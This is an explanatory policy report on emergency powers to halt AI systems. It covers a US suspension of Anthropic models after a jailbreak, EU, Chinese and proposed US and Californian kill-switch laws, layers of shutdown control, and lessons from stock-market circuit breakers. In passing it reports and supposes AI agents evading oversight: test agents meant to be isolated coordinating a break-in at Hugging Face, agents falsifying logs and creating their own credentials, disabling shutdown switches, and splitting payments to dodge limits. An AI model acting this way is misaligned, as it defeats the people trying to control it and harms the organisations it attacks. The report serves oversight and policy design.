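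Nobody outside the administration reviewed the decision before it took effect, and the administration itself did little formal review. Kessler testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review ordinary licence applications, but an "is informed" letter doesn't require their approval. Four House members, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process attached to one of the laws he cited. Their letter, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), also asked who would decide when the models could return. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) lists the NSA, the national cyber director and the White House science office among those who joined the technical talks after the models went offline.

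Kessler said that risk assessment was the job of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had supposedly forced the government to act. Strong safeguards can still have a dangerous flaw, but that possibility was a good reason to consult the testers before acting.

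### The terms of the return

The order applied "until further notice", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Officials told Anthropic they would lift it once they were satisfied on security, but there was no public standard for what would satisfy them. Some reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many experts think is impossible today. Because the order had no expiry date, Anthropic had to negotiate to get it lifted, and Commerce never had to justify extending it.

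Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded three commitments. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The company filled in some of the details itself:

- A new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.
- Government testers get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
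- Anthropic tells officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and provides staff and computing power for joint research.
- With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

The scale would have been useful on 12 June. It would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first measure.

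Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The models could therefore be taken offline again just as suddenly.

### What the outage cost, and whether it was justified

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use Anthropic's older models, so for many of them the outage was probably a nuisance. The outage was worse for the security teams using Mythos to find flaws before attackers did. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The approved organisations lost two weeks of preparation, and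 Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned in the same article that defenders had only a short time to prepare before attackers made full use of such models.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They feared developers would start removing abilities that defenders need. The settlement partly supports that fear, because Anthropic admits its new filter blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

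Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable when it went offline, and several European politicians called for AI that Washington could not switch off. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a week before the order, the administration had directed its own agencies to make sure no company could disable an AI system US forces depend on. Yet it then made Anthropic cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to protect critical systems.

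Defenders of the order start from the danger of the model. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to control. Mayer Brown has doubts about the law but finds a factual basis in the public record for worrying about foreign military intelligence. A Lawfare column advised Anthropic to agree when the government asks it to reassess its guardrails.

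Kessler also argued that companies now know the bureau can restrict their models if they ignore the voluntary testing scheme Trump had set up on 2 June. The threat probably makes companies more cooperative, but it also makes the scheme much less voluntary. A company that expects the government to misread test results has a reason to share fewer of them.

Many critics don't object to the government having the power to stop dangerous models. Anthropic said in its protest that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators acknowledged that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They asked for standards for emergency action, a chance for companies to present technical evidence, and a way to appeal. They also asked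 how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability too dangerous to leave in service, a question on which Anthropic and the administration had disagreed in June.

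## What emergency powers over AI do governments have or propose?

The Commerce Department turned to export law in June because the United States has no law designed for stopping an AI system. Congress has never settled who may order a halt to a running model, what evidence they need, or who reviews the order afterwards. State AI laws make companies report, assess or disclose risks, as Perez points out, but they don't let officials interrupt an AI system. In the executive order on AI security he signed earlier in June, President Trump expressly declined to require licensing or approval for new models.

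The administration still prefers agreements to rules. On 29 September, the White House announced a "super intelligence" executive order and an industry accord, and the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Agreements work well until a company refuses a request. Officials then have to look again for a law that might apply.

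Proposals to fill this gap are usually called "kill switch" proposals. The term covers both a duty on companies to keep a working means of stopping their systems and a power for officials to order companies to use it, though a law can contain either without the other.

### Powers already in law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. That person usually works for the deployer, and the article gives regulators no power to stop a system themselves. Perez objects that the wording leaves open who may press the button, when, and what a safe state is. Going silent might be safe enough for the heater retailer's chat agent, but it is much less clear that an agent halfway through moving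 money between accounts can stop safely. The article is law, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the date from which the high-risk rules apply.

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national market surveillance authority (the kind of body that orders unsafe products off the market) must evaluate any AI system that it has good reason to think endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority tells the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't, the authority can provisionally ban or restrict the system in its own country. The measure stands unless another member state or the Commission objects within three months. Article 82 lets authorities act against a system that is dangerous even though it follows the rules, which is useful for anomalies because the rules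 didn't foresee them.

EU product law also addresses the complaint that emergency orders come without a hearing. An authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before acting against it. In an urgent case it may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its own decision. Self-review is a weak safeguard, but Commerce was not required to give Anthropic even that much in June.

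The European Commission holds this power over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows it to "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026.

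Article 93 oddly sets a lower threshold for a recall than for reducing a risk. The Commission can ask for a recall if it considers one necessary and appropriate, but it can ask a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Before making either request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and can make any resulting promises binding. Anthropic's dispute with the US government ended in much the same way, except that the two sides had to improvise the procedure.

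European officials can already take a model off their market. But the procedures are meant for recalling faulty products, and would be poorly suited to stopping an agent in the middle of breaking into hospitals' computer systems. They also apply only to the European market, so a developer could keep offering a recalled model elsewhere.

Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI services have allowed regulators to order a company to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. China's emergency framework for AI adds a four-phase plan for handling incidents, from preparation to a review afterwards. A South Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of "intelligent information services". The British government has refused to adopt a kill switch.

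How to end a stop gets less attention than how to begin one. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explained how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may run again. Anthropic spent two weeks in June negotiating over when a stopped system could run again.

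### The bills in Congress

The bill closest to a true emergency power is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The secretary of homeland security could order developers to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Neither could veto an order, but both would at least know about it in advance.

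Congressman Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* lists the events that might justify an order:

- at least ten deaths, or at least $100 million in economic damage
- attempts by an AI system to conceal its capabilities or evade a shutdown order
- a loss of control

The bill defines a loss of control as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend, according to *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026). This definition is very broad because developers don't intend most of the particular things their models do. Its scope would depend almost entirely on how the department interpreted "risky".

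The bill is much narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices. If a company offers such a system to others, the bill applies only if the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If the department applied this revenue test to each model separately, a new model would be exempt at first, when people know least about it. Fable 5, for example, was three days old when Commerce acted. The department could close this gap by treating all of a company's versions as one system, if the final text allowed it.

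Fines would be large even for companies of this size, reaching $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Lieu presented it as a response to models that escape their guardrails. The bill probably wouldn't have covered that break-in, which began during an OpenAI test of an unreleased model, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to third parties. The drafting date likely explains this gap. The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) was published as a draft dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, so the break-in seems to have influenced the bill's timing more than its wording. The exclusion could easily be rewritten to end once a system under test affects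 anyone outside the test.

The bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in about a month.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three broader proposals that would build a permanent regulator first. All three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

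Evaluators already working inside a company could give a government much better information for an emergency order. In June, a regulator with its own staff at Anthropic could have asked them about the jailbreak.

Congress also has to decide whether a federal power would replace state ones. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws where they protect people more than federal law does. Lieu also wants federal standards to be a minimum. The decision matters most to California, where most of the leading American developers are based and officials are working on their own shutdown power.

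### California's plan

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of their models. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom revived the idea two years later, after a series of incidents with rogue AI systems.

California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI laws, including whether to require a kill switch for frontier models. An independent verification organisation, a private body that the state has certified to examine AI systems, would keep checking that the switch works. The order itself does not give anyone the power to shut down an AI system.

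The checking may be the best idea in the order, because a developer that last tested its switch two model generations ago risks an outage like Cloudflare's. But there are no verifiers yet, and the order gives the agency until May 2027 to work out how organisations can apply to become one.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November and went further than the order. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that developers have verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and that the state have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also recommends letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The advisers included Gillian Hadfield of Johns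 Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Newsom leaves office in January, so the next governor would sign or veto the bill. The hardest part to draft will probably be the timing of court review. If a judge must approve a shutdown in advance, the power may come too late to help. If the state can act first, the law needs a deadline for a judge to review the order, or a mistaken finding could keep a company closed for weeks.

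| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Who could order a stop | On what finding | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 79 and 82 | Law | National market surveillance authorities | The system poses a risk | Companies that supply or use the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Law, enforceable since August | European Commission | A recall is necessary and appropriate | Developers of general-purpose models |
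| China's interim measures of 2023 | Law | Regulators | A violation is serious, or the company won't correct it | Providers of generative AI services |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in a House committee | Secretary of homeland security | Deaths, damage, evasion or loss of control | Companies above the cost and revenue thresholds |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposals in Congress | Federal government | The model is dangerous | Frontier developers |
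| California's executive order | In force | Nobody | None | Nobody |
| California's November report | Recommendation | The state | An emergency | AI developers |

### Finding the right switch

Even if one of these proposals becomes law, an official who decides that an AI system must stop still has to find the right shutdown control and someone who can operate it.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a series of levels at which someone could intervene, from the hardware and buildings that an AI system needs up to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical control to carry out a stop. The owner may be a cloud company or network operator that has never dealt with the model's developer.

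Options at a single level also vary widely in scope. An engineer could block one network address or cut the connections between thousands, and a data centre operator could disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader measures interrupt more innocent people, so Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident. Officials also need to know where the incident is coming from, who owns the relevant switch, how to reach that owner, and how to verify that the measure worked.

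Those questions are easy to answer if a criminal is using a commercial model through an ordinary account, because the developer can close the account and, if necessary, block the criminal's network address. They are far harder if an agent has escaped without its deployer noticing, because officials may have to combine several broad measures and get several companies to act together.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how an emergency order could fail. Until OpenAI traced the agents to itself, a homeland security secretary with full emergency powers would not have known which company to send the order to. Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but it could not switch off agents running on someone else's computers.

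Even knowing which company was responsible would not have made the attack simple to stop. OpenAI's test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and set up a message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Stopping the one agent that Hugging Face happened to notice would have left hundreds running.

Perez argues from cases like this that the law on stopping machines developed around machines that stay in one place. A chemical plant has to shut down in a set sequence, and a railway has to coordinate a stop across a network, but the people responsible know where the equipment is. With an AI agent, the developer controls the model, the deployer controls the instructions and credentials, a cloud company controls the servers, and other firms control the systems on which the agent acts, so none of them controls every point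 where someone must stop it.

Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain a way to stop an agent at every site where someone can halt one, along with emergency authority to order stops at the infrastructure level. Supervisors and independent evaluators would get an enforceable right to the evidence they need to justify a stop. The infrastructure power is the most important addition, because the American bills mostly address the companies that build and sell models. It is also the easiest to abuse, because an official who can order a cloud company to disconnect a customer has power over many businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

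### Cutting the electricity

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, concludes that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could lawfully cut power to a rogue AI quickly enough.

The paper arranges the possible responses to an out-of-control system as a ladder, with the least precise and most costly at the end:

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
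|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
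| 5. Force network providers to disconnect it | Internet and data centre companies | Officials miss one of many connections, or lack clear legal authority |
| 6. Cut the grid connection | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, retrains it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself, extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and sends its owner false logs. The developer of the original model can't help, because its licence gives it no control over the retrained version or the machines it runs on.

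The AI Kill Switch Act might not help either. A mid-sized firm would probably fall below the revenue threshold, because it would be unlikely to earn $500 million a year from one system. The large developer whose model the firm built on could be above the threshold and still have nothing to switch off, so the Act would miss the system doing the damage.

To cut the power, officials would first have to find the building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a dangerous agent could be in many more places, and these are smaller and harder to spot. Data centres also have backup generators so that they can survive the loss of the grid, and in two recent events they kept running after their grid connection was cut. An order to a utility would therefore achieve little until someone also turned off the backup supply. That would mean going to the site or persuading the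 operator, who could shut down the machines directly if willing to cooperate.

Existing US emergency laws are no more helpful. The best-known federal emergency power over electricity, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, lets the energy secretary order plants to run and lines to connect during a shortage. Officials responding to an AI emergency would need something close to the opposite power. For communications, a 1934 law lets the president close facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one, which would be a poor fit for an incident such as a rogue AI agent sending false invoices.

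If the companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side, initially for up to 14 days. This is a decent model for an emergency stop because an outsider makes the decision and the order is short-lived. But the government still needs a legal claim against whoever receives the order and enough evidence to persuade a judge, perhaps while the AI agent is falsifying the records.

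The paper deliberately says less about the worst emergencies. In a civilisational crisis, officials might well ignore the legal obstacles. At the other extreme, if an agent can move to new computers faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order, cutting power is unlikely to work at all. Cutting power is useful only between these extremes, when the system is dangerous, people know where it is and it can't quickly move elsewhere. It is therefore a weak last resort and doesn't justify neglecting the earlier steps.

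Colgan and colleagues also complain that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how to stop it. The criticism is mostly fair, although California's plan to verify shutdown protocols is an attempt to address this gap. Much of the remaining work is routine and cheap. For example, a regulator could keep an up-to-date list of phone numbers for data centre operators and practise using it.

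### The switch as a target

A built-in off switch for a widely used model is an obvious target. A hacker who took control of it could shut the model down without understanding it or getting past its safeguards. A foreign government might use it to disable the AI systems that American companies rely on for cyber defence, just before breaking into those companies. An AI system acting to avoid shutdown could also disable the switch, and Colgan and colleagues warn that an agent might compromise the computers that would carry a shutdown order.

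Attackers have already targeted an industrial shutdown system. Refineries and chemical plants have safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous, and Feldgoise and colleagues cite these as an established form of kill switch. In 2017 attackers put malicious software, later named Triton, into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Somebody had left a physical key on the controllers in the position that allowed reprogramming. The attackers' mistakes caused the controllers to shut down the plant, which led to the discovery of the attack. The industry responded by protecting its shutdown systems better, since running a chemical plant without one would be extremely dangerous.

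AI companies also have shutdown controls, including the means Anthropic used to withdraw its models in June and OpenAI's central control over its research systems. Hackers can already try to take over these controls. A legal duty to keep them working and have outsiders test them would add little to that danger, and might help someone notice a control that is set incorrectly.

The AI Kill Switch Act works through orders that companies carry out themselves. A direct connection from a government office to the companies' servers would be much riskier, because one break-in could affect several companies at once. Under the Act, an intruder at the Department of Homeland Security could forge an order, but someone at the company would still have to believe it, and could call the department on a known number to check. A company should accept the few minutes' delay before shutting down a model worldwide,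 but could skip the call when the order concerns a single account.

The levels that CSET describes also help here. Someone who steals access to the switch that suspends one customer can do limited harm, so a company can give that switch to many employees and keep it easy to use. Turning everything off can require two people on separate systems. Greater security makes a shutdown slower, and the two-person rule might even benefit an agent that has stolen one employee's credentials. Letting one person order a partial stop immediately, while others consider a full one, would reduce that problem.

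None of this protects a hospital that depends on a single model, because the hospital loses the service whether a hacker, a regulator or a mistake caused the shutdown. Perez proposes fallbacks that don't rely on AI for when a stop fails. They would also be useful when a stop works, since the hospital would still have patients to treat.

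## What do stock market circuit breakers show about automatic halts?

Every power described so far depends on somebody deciding, under pressure, that a system should stop. Stock exchanges decide in advance. They publish a condition, computers check for it all day, and trading halts when prices meet it. US exchanges adopted the first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. Regulators hoped a pause would let investors learn what was happening instead of selling in a panic.

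### How the US rule works

The US rule compares the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, with its previous day's close. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advice from large trading firms, describes the procedure. Each morning a shared data system calculates the three index levels that would trip the breaker, and from 9:30 a.m. it checks the index every second.

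- A fall of 7% halts trading in all US stocks and stock options for 15 minutes.
- A fall of 13% halts it for another 15 minutes.
- A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

The two shorter halts can each happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. If the market recovers and then falls through 7% again, it stays open.

When the 15 minutes are up, trading can resume without anyone certifying that the panic is over. Each stock's home exchange holds an auction, which collects the waiting orders and matches buyers with sellers. Other exchanges start trading the stock again once the home exchange has reopened it.

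Individual stocks have a separate system, called limit up-limit down (LULD), which sets a price band around a reference price. According to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*, the band extends 5% on either side for large companies' shares priced above $3, and 10% for most smaller companies' shares. A large company's share with a reference price of $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25. The LULD Plan prevents trades outside the band. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the stock's home exchange pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five. A burst of bad orders that lasts less than 15 seconds may therefore not trigger a pause.

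### The four halts of March 2020

Before 2020, the market-wide breaker had stopped trading on only one day, in October 1997. In 2020, it stopped trading four times in ten days as Covid-19 spread, each time after the market fell 7%.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
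| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The mechanism for halting and restarting trading worked. More than 9,000 stocks and similar securities stopped trading promptly, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

It is harder to tell whether the halts helped. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm, based partly on evidence that quoted prices fluctuated less after trading resumed. But its members were assessing their own rule. The first minutes of a trading day are also usually the most volatile, so some of that calm would probably have come without a halt. WFE, a trade body for exchanges, also found that prices stabilised afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a comparison group to isolate the effect of the halts,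 and its results were more mixed. Volatility rose immediately after reopening, but so did buying of the stocks that had fallen hardest.

Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning before the halts and thinks it would probably have been fine without them, as Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Chen may well be right, but the four halts stopped trading for only an hour in total and did no visible damage, which is a good argument for keeping automatic pauses short.

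### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

On Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m., and trading halted for 15 minutes. By 1:33 p.m. the index had fallen 7% and the market had closed. On Thursday the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., and the index reached a 7% loss about one minute after trading resumed (Kohlmann, 2016, *China's regulators change rules*). Regulators suspended the breaker that day.

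The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart. An investor who was still worried when the first halt ended had good reason to sell at once, because another small fall would stop trading until the next day. American exchanges had a similar problem in 1997. They had set their thresholds in points, which became a smaller percentage of the index as the market rose. On 27 October the first halt came after a fall of 4.54%. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., and 24 minutes later a second halt closed the market for the day with the Dow down about 7%. The following year, the exchanges raised the thresholds and set them further apart.

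The breaker was probably not the only cause of China's slump. A six-month ban on sales by big shareholders was due to end that Friday, and the currency was losing value. A spokesman for the Chinese regulator said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good (Reuters, *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout*, 2016).

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

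Economists call the suspected rush to sell before a halt the "magnet effect", because the threshold seems to pull prices towards it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a mathematical model that compares a market with and without a breaker. An investor who owns shares when trading stops can't sell them if bad news arrives during the halt. Shares become riskier to hold as a halt gets more likely, so some investors sell early. The price has to drop to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer and gives the remaining investors more reason to sell.

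The model predicts that volatility will rise faster and faster as the market nears the threshold. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in trading records from 2013 to 2020 for S&P 500 futures, which let traders bet on the index. But a market down 6% is usually volatile for other reasons, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the breaker caused the rise.

China's experience gives a better comparison because the breaker was introduced and withdrawn quickly. In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues looked for sudden price jumps in each minute of futures trading. They found 13 in 2,700 minutes just before the breaker took effect (0.48%) and 10 in 624 minutes while it was in force (1.60%). Jumps became more likely as the index neared the threshold. In an earlier period without a breaker, when the index had fallen far enough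 to trip one, distance from the same level made no clear difference to the likelihood of jumps. Ten jumps are not many, though, and neither ordinary volatility nor the chance of a further fall rose near the threshold.

Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, used more than 30 million observations of individual Chinese stocks and found that prices tended to keep falling near the thresholds, which is known as a magnet effect. The effect was stronger near the threshold that closed the market for the day than near the one that triggered a 15-minute halt. This fits the theory, since the prospect of being stuck overnight is worse than that of a short wait. However, one study, *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?*, reports no magnet effect between China's two thresholds.

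The American halts of 2020 are weak evidence on whether traders rush to sell as a halt approaches. WFE found that traders held back just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group argued that the thresholds did not draw prices toward them, because prices kept falling after each halt without reaching 13%. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush, and a fall after a halt doesn't show why people sold before it. Better support for the group's view comes from 11 March, when the index fell 6.07% and then turned back.

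The magnet effect was probably real in China and is probably much weaker in the United States, where the first threshold is further from the losses of an ordinary bad day and the first halt is short.

### When halts and markets fall out of step

On 24 August 2015, US exchanges did not halt the whole market, but their automatic system for individual securities paused trading 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Of these pauses, 1,058 were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many shares but trade like a single share. They affected 327 products, an average of more than three pauses each, while 80% of such products had none.

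A fund's price normally follows the prices of the shares it owns. Many of those shares weren't trading yet that morning, so traders had to guess what the funds were worth. By 9:35 a.m. the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, according to *Equity Market Volatility*, a study by staff at the SEC, the US markets regulator. Late openings can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund holding Nasdaq stocks also swung wildly even though those stocks had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses to a surge in trading just as the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell were pulling back.

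The late openings also distorted the S&P 500, the index that triggers the market-wide breaker. The index still used Friday's closing prices for stocks that had not opened in New York, so it showed a fall of only 5.2% when the largest fund that tracks it was down 7.8%. With up-to-date prices, the index would probably have fallen more than 7% and triggered a halt of the whole market. The company that runs the index later changed how it calculates it.

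A smaller problem arose between linked markets in March 2020, when the Chicago exchange that trades S&P 500 futures did not receive the stock exchanges' automatic halt signal. Its staff listened on a conference call and manually stopped trading about a minute after each breach. Around 4,400 contracts traded during those delays.

### What an AI circuit breaker could measure

AI researchers also use "circuit breaker" for a training method that changes a model so that it refuses harmful requests. A breaker like the stock market's would instead sit outside the model and stop a running system when a measurement crossed a set threshold.

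The main advantage of an automatic halt is that nobody can lobby against it on the day. Anthropic could negotiate with the Commerce Department over Fable 5, but no chief executive can negotiate a delay when a fall in the S&P 500 triggers a trading halt. People can still lobby over where to set the threshold, and regulators can scrap a circuit breaker, as Chinese regulators did, but these arguments happen before or after the emergency, when more people can take part.

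A breaker needs a number that a computer can read quickly and that rises when things go wrong. Three candidates are fairly easy to collect for AI agents:

| Quantity | Possible automatic response | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to use tools or data without permission | Suspend the agent's credentials | Harm done with permissions the agent does have |
| Spending, refunds or orders per hour | Block further payments but let the agent keep talking | Many agents that each stay under their own limit |
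| Share of tasks that fail an automatic check | Bring back the previous version | Mistakes that the check can't recognise |

The heater retailer's automatic return to the old version was a breaker of this kind, but it counted complaints, which happy customers had no reason to make. An hourly limit on the agent's replacements of any one product would have been much more likely to stop the shipments before eight o'clock. The limit would sometimes trigger unnecessarily, perhaps after a lorry-load of heaters arrived broken, and staff would then have to approve replacements themselves for a while. That is a minor inconvenience, but the limit would not have prevented the dangerous advice.

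The break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to set limits both on individual AI agents and on groups of them, as stock markets do at two levels. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents shared in the attack, so a limit on each agent might have missed it. A limit on their combined activity could have caught it if someone had chosen the right things to add up.

Some dangers have no useful number that could trigger an automatic halt. OpenAI had no measure of flattery when it updated ChatGPT in April 2025. If a model gives one person serious help with a biological weapon, that one conversation among many millions won't noticeably change any average. Experts have to judge how severe a jailbreak is. An agent that falsifies its own logs, like the one Colgan and colleagues imagine, can corrupt the number a halt depends on. In all these cases a person has to notice something and escalate it step by step.

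### Restarting an AI system automatically

Automatic restarts suit markets because the situation can change during the pause, as investors read the news and new buyers arrive. An agent with bad instructions will still have them 15 minutes later. An automatic restart makes sense after a temporary fault, such as an overloaded payment service that made the agent repeat its orders, but otherwise someone should find the cause first. Even then, the auction is a better model than switching everything back on at once. The retailer could bring the agent back for 2% of chats, with the replacement tool still off.

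China's mistake would be easy to repeat. Suppose the retailer pauses its agent at 100 replacements an hour and shuts it down for the weekend at 120. Customers who waited through the pause would all come back at once, and the backlog could trigger the shutdown even if nothing was wrong.

AI systems could also have versions of the magnet effect. A business that learns its daily limit is nearly used up has a reason to send its remaining jobs immediately, which uses up the limit sooner. An agent trained to finish tasks might, even without harmful intent, treat a payment threshold as an obstacle and split one large payment into several small ones to stay below it. Hiding the exact threshold from the agent might help, although customers would still need to know roughly when their service could stop.

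Halts can also spread. Stopping the retailer's agent sends its customers to the telephone queue. If hundreds of companies use the same model, one fault could trip many of their breakers at once. If those companies then switch to the same backup model, they might overload it. Stock exchanges run joint tests four times a year to prepare for coordinated halts, and AI companies and their customers could do the same.

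## What do incident command and operators' emergency powers show?

When no numerical threshold can trigger a halt, a person has to take charge. Fire services have a system for deciding who that is, and aviation and nuclear regulators have rules for when the person in charge may depart from the regulations. An AI company needs both, because an engineer in charge of an emergency may still lack the authority to skip a test.

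### One commander for a wildfire

In 1970, fires in California killed 16 people, destroyed 700 buildings and burned more than half a million acres in 13 days. The agencies fighting them tried hard to cooperate but struggled to communicate and coordinate, according to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, a history of the research programme that Congress funded the following year. The U.S. Forest Service lists incompatible radios, differing terminology, unclear lines of authority and too many people reporting to one supervisor among the problems. It says the worst was probably that the response's aims were unclear or missing.

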